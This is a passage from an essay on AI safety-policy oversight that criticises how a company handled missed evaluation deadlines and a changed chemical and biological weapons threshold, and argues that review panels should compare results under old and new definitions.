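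Missed deadlines are another sign, especially if the company responds by relaxing the schedule. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay did no obvious harm, Anthropic reported it openly, and its argument is reasonable. But if a company keeps missing deadlines and extending them, how often it checks for danger comes to depend on its workload.

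It is most worrying when a company removes a risk, or raises its threshold, just as measurements of that risk are rising. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Three months later, according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such attackers significant help but concluded that they didn't meet the new threshold.

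Anthropic says the new wording better fits the threat it is concerned about. This may well be true, since a well-funded team can get significant help from many tools that don't replace its experts. But the same models might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. A review panel should ask for the result under both definitions before it accepts a change like this, and should be most insistent when only the old definition would require the company to act.
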